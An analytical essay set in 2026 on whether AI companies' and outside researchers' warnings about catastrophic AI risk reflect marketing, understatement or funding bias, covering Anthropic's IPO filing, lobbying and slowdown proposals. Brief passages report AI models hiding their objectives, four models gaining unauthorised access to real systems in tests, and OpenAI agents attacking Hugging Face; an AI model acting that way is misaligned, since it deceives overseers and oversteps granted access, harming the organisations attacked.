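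The bias in company-sponsored drug trials was toward finding too few harms. If AI companies behaved like drug companies, their staff would understate the danger. The claim that AI warnings are marketing assumes that AI is an unusual product whose makers gain when people think it could kill them. That is conceivable, since an AI able to take over the world could also do a lot of profitable work, but it shouldn't be assumed.

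### Two opposite theories

According to the marketing theory, talk of danger advertises the product's power, attracts investors and invites rules that keep out rivals. Seymour and Serazio called the warnings a sales pitch in their articles, and many other critics agree. Quartz called a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a positioning statement". In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer traces the pattern back to 2019, when OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full, and complains that warnings and fundraising keep falling in the same week.

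The timing of Amodei's essays is weaker evidence than it sounds. His September essay came ten days before a new model, and his November essay came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so the critic's examples don't all fall in the same week as a company event. Anthropic releases models so often that almost anything its chief executive publishes will appear close to a launch or a financial event. The blog's author admits to having no proof that anyone planned the timing.

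Other critics focus on regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that Amodei's proposals would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) paraphrases him. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) warned that without start-ups, "large, deep-pocketed incumbents will control the market." They work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, so they have a stake in light rules for small companies. One of their nine proposals is protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks, so they don't treat the danger as invented.

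The opposite theory is that companies gain by reassuring people, because fear drives customers away and leads governments to regulate. The L.A. Times reported that Jacob Coxon said OpenAI and Anthropic were downplaying how powerful their systems could become. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the AI race to Boeing's competition with Airbus, which led Boeing to hide the limitations of the 737 Max. Amodei made a version of this argument in 2025, when he wrote that companies might become less willing to disclose their safety tests as models grew more powerful, so the law should require disclosure (summarised in CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*).

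Careful readers evidently disagree about whether Amodei's writing is alarmist or complacent. The blogger thezvi, who thinks the danger is very great, finds him too cheerful. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the most frustrating thing about the essays is that Amodei "feels obligated to open with stories about AI's great potential".

The theories lead to different predictions:

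| | If warnings are marketing | If companies play the danger down |
|---|---|---|
| Private speech | Leaders are calmer than in public | Leaders are more worried than in public |
| Staff and outsiders | Staff sound more worried than outsiders | Staff sound less worried than outsiders |
| Lobbying | For rules that only big companies can afford | Against strict rules, or for weaker ones than they praise in public |
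| Slowing down | A lot of talk and little sacrifice | Little talk, and resistance to any delay |

A company could also exaggerate the dangers of future AI while playing down the faults of the model it sells today. This would attract publicity without inviting lawsuits, and it would be hard to distinguish from honest concern.

The survey evidence doesn't favour the theory that companies' warnings about AI are marketing. Academics and industry researchers gave the same median probability of catastrophe in 2023, although few staff from frontier companies took part.

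### Documents from the OpenAI trial

Executives are most likely to reveal a difference between their public and private opinions in documents they never expected to publish. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024 for abandoning its non-profit mission, and the case brought out thousands of pages of internal documents. The Standard's *Elon Musk trial against Sam Altman to reveal OpenAI power struggle* quotes the 2017 diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who was worried about who would control the company and wondered about Musk, "Is he the glorious leader that I would pick?"

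The trial also produced evidence of an early quarrel at OpenAI. Musk had called an intern a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety at a company meeting. Amodei, who then led a safety team at OpenAI, helped present the intern with a trophy of a golden donkey's backside, according to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup*. Marketing is a poor explanation for this quarrel, because its only audience was OpenAI's own staff and the company had no chatbot to advertise until long after Musk left its board in early 2018.

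Testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, better fits the theory that companies play down danger. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports that Murati said Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". If she is right, someone at the top saw a safety check as an obstacle. But the check covered only one product, and a person can skip a safety check on today's model while sincerely fearing a much more powerful one.

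The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Neither the diary nor the testimony shows an executive privately treating the danger as a way to sell AI. This is only weak evidence against the marketing theory, because the dispute was over OpenAI's conversion into a business. Musk also warns about AI, so his lawyers had no reason to look for proof that the danger was invented. Still, this evidence is the best test so far of Coxon's claim that executives express more fear in private than in the press.

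### What Anthropic told its investors

In its autumn 2026 prospectus for prospective shareholders, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A draft that Reuters saw in September devoted 80 of its 261 pages to risks and 48 to the business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, had devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section of the public version at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

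Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors this concern exists even "within our organization". The company wrote that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, so it might become less able to measure how well they follow human intentions. It also warned that no single insurer could cover the damage from a catastrophe, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either. More concretely, Mills reports Anthropic's admission that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests.

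Part of this is legal self-protection. A company that has warned its shareholders about a danger is harder to sue if the harm occurs, so lawyers may want the warning in the document whether or not the executives believe it. But lawyers at other companies are cautious too, and Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to such extremes. A likely reason is that its leaders had already said so much about the danger in public that leaving it out would have been hard to defend. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

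Before the filing became public, The State of AI, a small website, expected Anthropic to describe catastrophic risk in the safer business language of regulation, reputation and liability. Anthropic used that language, but it also wrote plainly about existential risk. It therefore gave investors much the same warning as it gave everyone else, even though a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences that one in an interview usually doesn't.

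It is doubtful that the warning attracted money. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research thought that misbehaving models raised doubts about whether AI companies could keep growing. Small investors "have every reason to question that path", he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Still, the share offering raised $81 billion, according to Tech Trenches, so the warning can't have frightened many buyers away. Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion after seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, but its huge losses and its dependence on two customers for nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue could easily explain the gap.

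People who think Anthropic understates the problem can also cite the prospectus. The company told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that constant new releases were "inherent to remaining at the frontier". It had said earlier that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July. This seems very little for a company whose chief executive sees at least a 10% chance of disaster. Perhaps he doesn't feel the danger as strongly as he describes it, or he thinks rivals would overtake Anthropic if it devoted more to safety. The percentage isn't enough to tell which is true, and some safety work needs people more than computing power.

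### What the companies ask governments for

If warnings were meant to keep out rivals, we would expect companies to ask for rules that burden others much more than themselves. Some requests by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seem to fit this pattern. In July 2023 he told the US Senate that the growth of open models, which anyone can download, was going down "a very dangerous path", according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic doesn't sell open models. In June 2025 he opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and proposed a federal rule requiring companies to publish their safety policies. He acknowledged that Anthropic already did this and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies.

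His later proposals would cost Anthropic more. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued in June 2026 that AI was moving far too fast for political institutions to keep up. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* sets out what Anthropic proposed with it:

- qualified outside testers would have to check models for dangers in four areas, including loss of human control;
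- a government agency could block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk;
- companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

The rules would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This counts against the theory that Anthropic wants to shut out small rivals, because the rules would cover Anthropic but exempt a typical start-up. Tech Trenches objects that a laboratory trying to reach the frontier would face the same overheads as Anthropic with a fraction of the money. But under the June thresholds, such a laboratory would have no obligations until it was very large. The objection is stronger against Amodei's November proposals, which would let a government agency set the thresholds.

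A leaked document better shows what Anthropic wanted in private. In October 2026, Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress, and the full 37 pages came out three days later. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said this would cancel parts of a California law that Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

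This is the clearest case of a difference between Anthropic's public and private positions, and it supports the theory that companies play down danger more than it supports the marketing theory. The company asked in private for weaker government powers than it had praised in public. But it still asked Congress to let the government stop dangerous models, which would be a strange request from people who privately thought the danger was imaginary. Two days after the full text appeared, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state laws, and in November Amodei wrote that federal law should be a minimum that states could exceed.

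President Donald Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", but he also said that strict regulation would drive the companies asking for it "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). If he is right about bankruptcy, the companies are arguing against their own interest, and other critics are wrong to expect the same rules to help them dominate the market.

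### The September calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination between companies in democratic countries, and eventually an international agreement. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day.

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions the possibility that Amodei's support for a slowdown was "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" but chooses to take him at his word. Alberto also observes that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. A slowdown would help those two companies stay ahead, so they have a selfish reason to want one. That motive doesn't explain why Musk and Hassabis agreed, since a slowdown could keep their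 companies behind.

Amodei's description of the danger also makes his company look good. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes an interview in which he said the probability of something bad happening was "very low" if we build AI the right way and "very high" if we build it the wrong way. A customer could reasonably conclude that they should buy from the company that builds AI carefully. Many outside researchers also think the risk depends on how companies behave, so his statement may be both good advertising and true.

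Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay appeared. According to Smartmania, Geoffrey Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much this is a coordination problem and that they could simply stop on their own.

The companies reply that whoever stops alone loses customers, investors and researchers to the others. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) gives one example of OpenAI slowing down and one of it going ahead. After finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, which was expensive. But when outside testers later said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has also allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar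 protections.

### Six weeks' delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The company moved the start from November to January to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The six-week delay would probably have very little effect on the danger itself. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay.

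Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable, and he asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic's wait lasted the whole time AI was taking over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate doesn't independently confirm Lifland's.

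These estimates matter for judging Amodei's sincerity because if pausing one training run barely slows Anthropic's progress, a company that didn't believe in the danger would lose little by doing the same for publicity. Outsiders also can't check the original schedule, as Tech Trenches complains. But Anthropic had listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October prospectus, so it didn't invent the pause for the essay.

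Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement, according to the Greek business report *Anthropic* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026). A major index provider was adding the shares to its indexes at the end of the same day, which forces some funds to buy. The rise may therefore have had little to do with the essay, although it would also fit the marketing theory.

Other steps probably cost Anthropic more. It has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, while Google has released four new models since mid-October. Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi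 partly agrees but says that at other times it hasn't.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei stops short of supporting a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. These are serious reasons, and many people with no shares in Anthropic accept them, but they are also what one would expect to hear from someone whose company would lose most from a pause.

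### The lawsuit over the slowdown

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would give subscribers less for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they cite the July letter from company staff as evidence that the coordination began earlier. The letter is weak evidence of that because, as thezvi stresses, it did not call for any change of pace now.

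The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption from competition law. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one.

The suit suggests another way warnings could be profitable. Competitors can usually save money by agreeing to compete less, and a shared fear of catastrophe would give them a good excuse. But a real slowdown would strain Anthropic's finances if customers lost interest. Mills reports that the company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing and equipment, and that some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand.

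The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The case is therefore about whether the companies may respond to the danger together, not whether the danger exists. It has also created some legal risk for executives who publicly repeat the call for a slowdown.

### Executives, employees and sincere belief

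Most of this evidence is about executives, who own large numbers of shares, approve the lobbying and can time a statement to suit the company. An ordinary researcher has much less to gain from frightening the public. Someone with $3 million in Anthropic shares owns two millionths of a company worth $1.5 trillion. Even if their warning added $1 billion to its value, they would gain only $2,000 and might lose their job.

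Staff have other motives, such as the approval of colleagues. Anthropic employees may also face no penalty for a moderate warning, because their chief executive says the same. An employee who accuses the company of recklessness, as Coxon did when he resigned, is in a different position from one who repeats its official view.

A company can profit from a warning that its staff sincerely believe, so even an executive's motive for giving one doesn't show whether the executive believes it. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, so that those companies adopt the practice too. Anthropic's reputation for taking the danger seriously therefore attracts employees who take it seriously, and the company can benefit from their honesty.

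A sincere warning can still be weak evidence. Suppose a company hires so many worried people that 60% of its staff would warn of catastrophe if the danger were real and 50% would do so if it weren't. A warning from a randomly chosen employee then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the same as in the example of the company with something to sell, even though everyone is telling the truth. To find out whether such people are right, we have to look at their reasons, or at events that others can check, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how people on the American left began to accept AI risk as real and not as a "fake marketing tactic made up by the companies". She gives most of the credit to someone outside the industry, Senator Bernie Sanders.

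### What agreement from outsiders can refute

Some versions of the marketing argument can't explain why so many outsiders are worried. If concern about extinction existed only because companies paid for it, it would be rare among university researchers, but the anonymous surveys show that it isn't.

Even if outside researchers share the concern about AI, companies may still benefit from it or exaggerate it. A professor's estimate of a 5% chance of extinction at some unspecified date doesn't support Amodei's warning in September, reported by CBS News, that uncontrolled AI agents might be only six months away from seizing the internet. We also can't judge from that estimate whether Anthropic's draft bill was good policy, since a company could be right about the danger and still propose the solution that suits it best.

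Agreement from outside researchers doesn't prove that the danger is real, because people who aren't paid by an AI company can be wrong for other reasons. But it does make the case for concern less dependent on trusting the companies. A reader who treats everything Anthropic says as no evidence either way still has to assess what university researchers say.

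## The same argument applied to outside researchers

Outside researchers have no company salary to protect, but they need grants, and most care what their colleagues think. Critics have cited these interests to dismiss both outsiders who fear advanced AI and those who don't.

### Grants from donors who fear AI

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes a newsletter called "AI Panic", has spent years tracing the money behind warnings about AI. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she urges journalists to ask who is giving each warning, what ideas shaped it and "Who underwrites their work?" She names mainly Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried as the funders, and holds them responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations focused on existential risk from AI. Fortune (2025) reports her estimate that these three and the cryptocurrency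 developer Vitalik Buterin have given more than $1 billion. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, used her research to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI.

Researchers have a reason to find danger in AI if their next grant depends on people taking that danger seriously. Some grants also pay for persuasion. Weiss-Blatt (2026) points out in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* that the Future of Life Institute gave the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk.

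Donations on this scale help to explain why so many organisations warn about AI, so the number of organisations is weak evidence of the danger. The donations don't explain as well why anyone came to believe in the danger. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was already warning in the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, before effective altruism became a movement with money to give. Weiss-Blatt also describes Stop AI, a small group of volunteers around San Francisco who fear extinction and have no such funding.

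Donors also look for people who already agree with them, so we would expect grant holders to be worried even if the money never changed anyone's mind. The harm is more likely to come later, when a grant holder who starts to doubt the danger may keep quiet for fear of losing the next grant. The public then never hears the doubts of someone who knows the subject well.

### Paying for advisers in Congress

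In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity, and a fellow in a fourth senator's office had come straight from OpenAI.

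Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. Fellows were advising on laws for an industry in which their backer had personal ties and investments. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its programme officers sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that experts with this funding would push for government licences that only the largest companies could obtain.

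Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy and didn't select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but said it wouldn't expect any particular worldview. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares. He also argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic most, which other experts disputed. Licensing would supposedly benefit both companies, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed it that June because it looked like "picking winners".

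Stretton's objection is about who helps write the law, so it holds whether or not AI is dangerous. Voters can reasonably want to know who pays a senator's adviser. Fortune (2023), retelling the story four days later, called the influence covert. That goes too far, because Horizon had published details of its fellows on its website. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from, which seems the right remedy. But poor disclosure of who pays an adviser is not evidence that the adviser is wrong about AI.

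### Loyalty to a movement

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objects more to the ideas than to the money. Gebru (2022) argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and had created a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. She and the philosopher Émile Torres later used the acronym TESCREAL to group the movement with six other sets of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces their argument that the ideology behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence has roots in eugenics. In their view, people who expect AI to bring utopia belong to the same camp as those who expect it to bring extinction.

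Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, went further in September 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, he accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans and cited Bankman-Fried's fraud as a warning about them.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts part of Gebru and Torres's argument. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed, but both assume AI is one of the technologies that will most shape the future. But Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to redesign the human body or settle other planets.

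Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whatever their moral philosophy, and people who don't will worry more about something else. Loyalty to effective altruism can't explain Torres's concern, for example, because they reject the movement's philosophy. They support a moratorium on AI research and have written that, at the current rate of technological development, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if".

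It could still affect people inside the movement, whose friends and employers may share one view of AI. In *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (AFP, 2026), members interviewed at a conference in New York insisted that the movement has no leader and allows for differences. Loyal members would probably say this whether or not it was true, so it is weak evidence.

### Attention, jobs and shares

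Warnings can also make people famous. Weiss-Blatt quotes the newsletter writer David William Silva, who thinks public figures predicting extinction know they lack the evidence and treat their believers as "a market". Advocates do pay for attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI sponsored a SciShow episode on YouTube that drew 1.8 million views. But a group that believed humanity was in danger would advertise too, and the desire for fame can't explain anonymous survey answers.

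A job at an AI company is a more ordinary temptation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a decade of donations created a supply of trained people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that studied the beliefs behind its priorities, and then moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He announced the move in a long essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), after showing it to the communications staff of both organisations.

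Carlsmith started working on advanced AI in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, so he can't have taken up the subject to get a job there. Sounding worried also doesn't clearly help a researcher's career. It may help them join an Anthropic safety team, but it might hurt their chances at a company whose leaders think extinction from AI is science fiction.

The donors' investments raise a different problem. Moskovitz told Politico that he would put any returns from his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy. The Next Web argues that as more donations come from AI shares, funding for independent scrutiny will rise and fall with the value of the companies under scrutiny. A crash could therefore cut that funding just when the case for scrutiny had become stronger. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the reply that charities would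 at least keep what they had already received, whereas charities that had received FTX money faced demands to return it.

If donors' shares biased the researchers they fund, the bias would probably favour Anthropic, and a researcher who wanted to please an Anthropic shareholder would hardly call for closing the company. The researcher could instead come to favour solutions in which careful companies continue to build AI. Williams (2026) makes roughly this complaint in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to the companies. Sacks accuses the same movement of being too hostile to AI. Each may be right about different people, but a critic who uses the donors' shares to explain both alarm and complacency could use them to explain any view.

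### The dispute over AI Impacts

Critics have made the charge about funding most directly against AI Impacts. Scientific American reports that AI Impacts' backers include two effective altruist funders, Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and that some researchers think the movement influenced how the survey asked about extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and write that we should be sceptical of people who assess a technology in which they have a political or financial stake.

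Katja Grace's main reply, that money for this work is easy to find, addresses only the suspicion that she adjusts the survey to please donors. She adds in the AI Impacts FAQ that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias in who responds and then reintroduce bias to please a donor. That is fair, but a team can design a biased survey without trying to please anybody. Donors who fear extinction fund people who find the subject interesting, and those people write questions about it. Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs are "more all over the place than people think", which makes a shared agenda less likely but doesn't rule out a shared interest in extinction.

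The interests of the people who run the survey can affect which subjects it covers, how they word the questions and which result they put in the headline. Some features of the survey limit this influence. Its questions have stayed almost the same since 2016, so nobody has been rewording them each year to get a more alarming answer. In 2023, half the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction.

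The people who answered the survey are a different group. Few of these conference authors have a special interest in advanced AI, so very few can depend on grants from donors who fear extinction, and AI Impacts offered them the same payment regardless of their answers. So the donors' money could have distorted most of these answers only by affecting the questions or who chose to respond.

Leading questions might raise everyone's estimates, but they are much less likely to hide a difference between academics and company researchers, because both groups read the same questions. The UCL team, which dislikes AI Impacts' approach and has no obvious reason to protect it, also found that similar shares of the two groups named existential risk. So the dispute over funding is a good reason to be careful with the 51% figure, but it has little effect on the comparison between universities and companies.

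### Charges against outsiders who aren't worried

Many university researchers need company grants and computing power, and a professor who relies on Google for either might hesitate to call its work a threat to humanity. Abdalla and Abdalla showed how common such grants are, but they did not ask what the professors thought about extinction, so their figures can't show whether professors with company funding are more sceptical of that risk.

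It isn't obvious which opinion the money would encourage either. The head of Google DeepMind signed the statement on extinction, while Meta's chief AI scientist at the time dismissed the idea. Some sceptics, such as Emily Bender and Heidy Khlaaf, also criticise the companies severely, which would probably not help them win company grants. The evidence for this charge is thin, but better evidence would be easy to collect. A survey could ask respondents anonymously who funds their work, then compare the estimates of those with and without company money.

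Pride is harder to measure. People who have devoted their careers to a technology may resist the idea that it could be disastrous, and critics could say this about Yann LeCun. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have just as much to be proud of, now warn about the dangers of AI. Pride could also increase concern, since it is flattering to think you helped invent something powerful enough to end the world.

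There is better evidence of competition for attention, because some sceptics describe it openly. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He called the focus on cataclysmic risk "speculative science fiction". He also told Politico that people in Washington feel they "get one shot" at AI policy before Congress loses interest. If so, every hearing on extinction may take the place of one on his own agenda. Gebru's institute and other groups that study present harms also need donors, and they compete with a movement that has far more money.

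The reply is the same as for worried researchers. Venkatasubramanian presumably works on present harms because he thinks they are important, so his choice of subject reflects his beliefs and needn't have caused them. Present harms can also be real even if extinction is possible. A spokesperson for the RAND research institute, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, told Politico that analysts can discuss both at the same time.

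Some competitors concede more than their interests require. AlgorithmWatch (2025), a statement by a non-profit that works on the effects of existing systems, objects that superintelligence gets too much attention, but also says the organisation takes long-term risks seriously. A group that cared only about defeating its rivals would have had little reason to say so.

### When five warnings count as one

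Suppose that five people warn of a danger, and that each warning is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. If the five reached their opinions independently, a listener can multiply the likelihood ratios:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243.

A listener who had put the chance of danger at 10% should now put it at 96%. But if all five are repeating the same book and none has checked it, the last four warnings add nothing, so the ratio is still 3 and the listener should put the chance at only 25%.

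Usually we don't know whether people are repeating a common source, and even a small chance of it makes a big difference. Say that each person would give a warning with a probability of 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it weren't. If *s* is the chance that all five are repeating one source, which is itself right or wrong with those same probabilities, the ratio for five warnings is

(0.6*s* + 0.6⁵(1 − *s*)) ÷ (0.2*s* + 0.2⁵(1 − *s*)).

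| Chance that all five repeat one source | Combined likelihood ratio | An estimate of 10% rises to |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 243 | 96% |
| 1% | 36 | 80% |
| 10% | 6.4 | 42% |
| 50% | 3.4 | 27% |
| 100% | 3 | 25% |

The ratio falls so fast because five independent people would all give a false alarm only about three times in 10,000. When five people are wrong together, it is usually because they share a source. The same reasoning applies to five sceptics who say there is nothing to fear.

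Reading the same book doesn't always make people this dependent. If five mathematicians study the same proof and each would have noticed a mistake, their agreement is worth much more than one opinion. How much a group's agreement is worth depends on whether its members would all have missed the same error. Shared errors are a serious worry in arguments about future AI, because nobody can yet check the conclusion.

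### What the outsiders share

Many prominent people who worry about AI do draw on the same sources. Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, the online forum where Yudkowsky's followers gathered. Freethink quotes him as writing that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, agreement between Anthropic's leaders and Yudkowsky's research institute is partly agreement between people who learned from the same essays. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the New York conference, told AFP that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take AI safety "very seriously" today. He meant it as praise, but it also implies that much of the concern has a single origin.

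Outside researchers also share employers. Scripps News turned to Nate Soares and Thomas Larsen to make the case in its report on how AI might kill everyone. Larsen used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, so readers who counted them as two independent experts would be giving their agreement too much weight. The Free Press Journal reports that in September 2026 Josh Engels, a safety researcher at the non-profit METR, warned that current systems may not be aligned well enough to improve themselves safely. He counts as an outsider now, but he had only just left Google DeepMind, a frontier company.

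Sceptics also have common sources. Bender, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell wrote their best-known paper together, and Gebru and Mitchell had jointly led a team at Google. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make their case together, and O'Donovan and colleagues used their phrase "normal technology" to interpret the UCL survey. The survey's data are independent of Narayanan and Kapoor, but the conclusion that researchers see AI as a normal technology is less so.

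Some of the charges of bias also share sources. Sacks's attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex" relied on Weiss-Blatt's research, and Scientific American quoted her in its criticism of AI Impacts. Fortune's article about the congressional fellows summarised Politico's reporting. A reader could easily find half a dozen articles about the donors' influence that are based on two investigations.

Some outside researchers are more independent of effective altruism than others. Hinton and Bengio were famous for their research long before the movement existed, but they announced their fears late in their careers, when they could already have encountered its arguments. Torres rejects the movement but used to be a longtermist philosopher, someone who gives the far future great moral weight, so even this critic learned the subject from the same books as the movement's members.

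The survey respondents who had thought least about smarter-than-human machines have probably read the fewest of those books, and their median estimate of the risk was also 5%. That makes it hard to argue that the movement's literature created all the concern. But these respondents had also done the least to check their opinion, and may have picked it up from the news. People who know the arguments well have usually read the same authors, so it is hard to find someone who is both independent and well informed. The best candidates are probably researchers who came to the question from another field and can explain which step of the argument did or didn't convince them.

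### Would the critic say the same of an ally?

A critic who discounts a speaker for having a stake in a claim should be willing to discount someone with a similar stake in the opposite claim. The critic can still consistently give more trust to researchers who criticise their own funders, because those researchers are speaking against their own interests, as the previous section explained.

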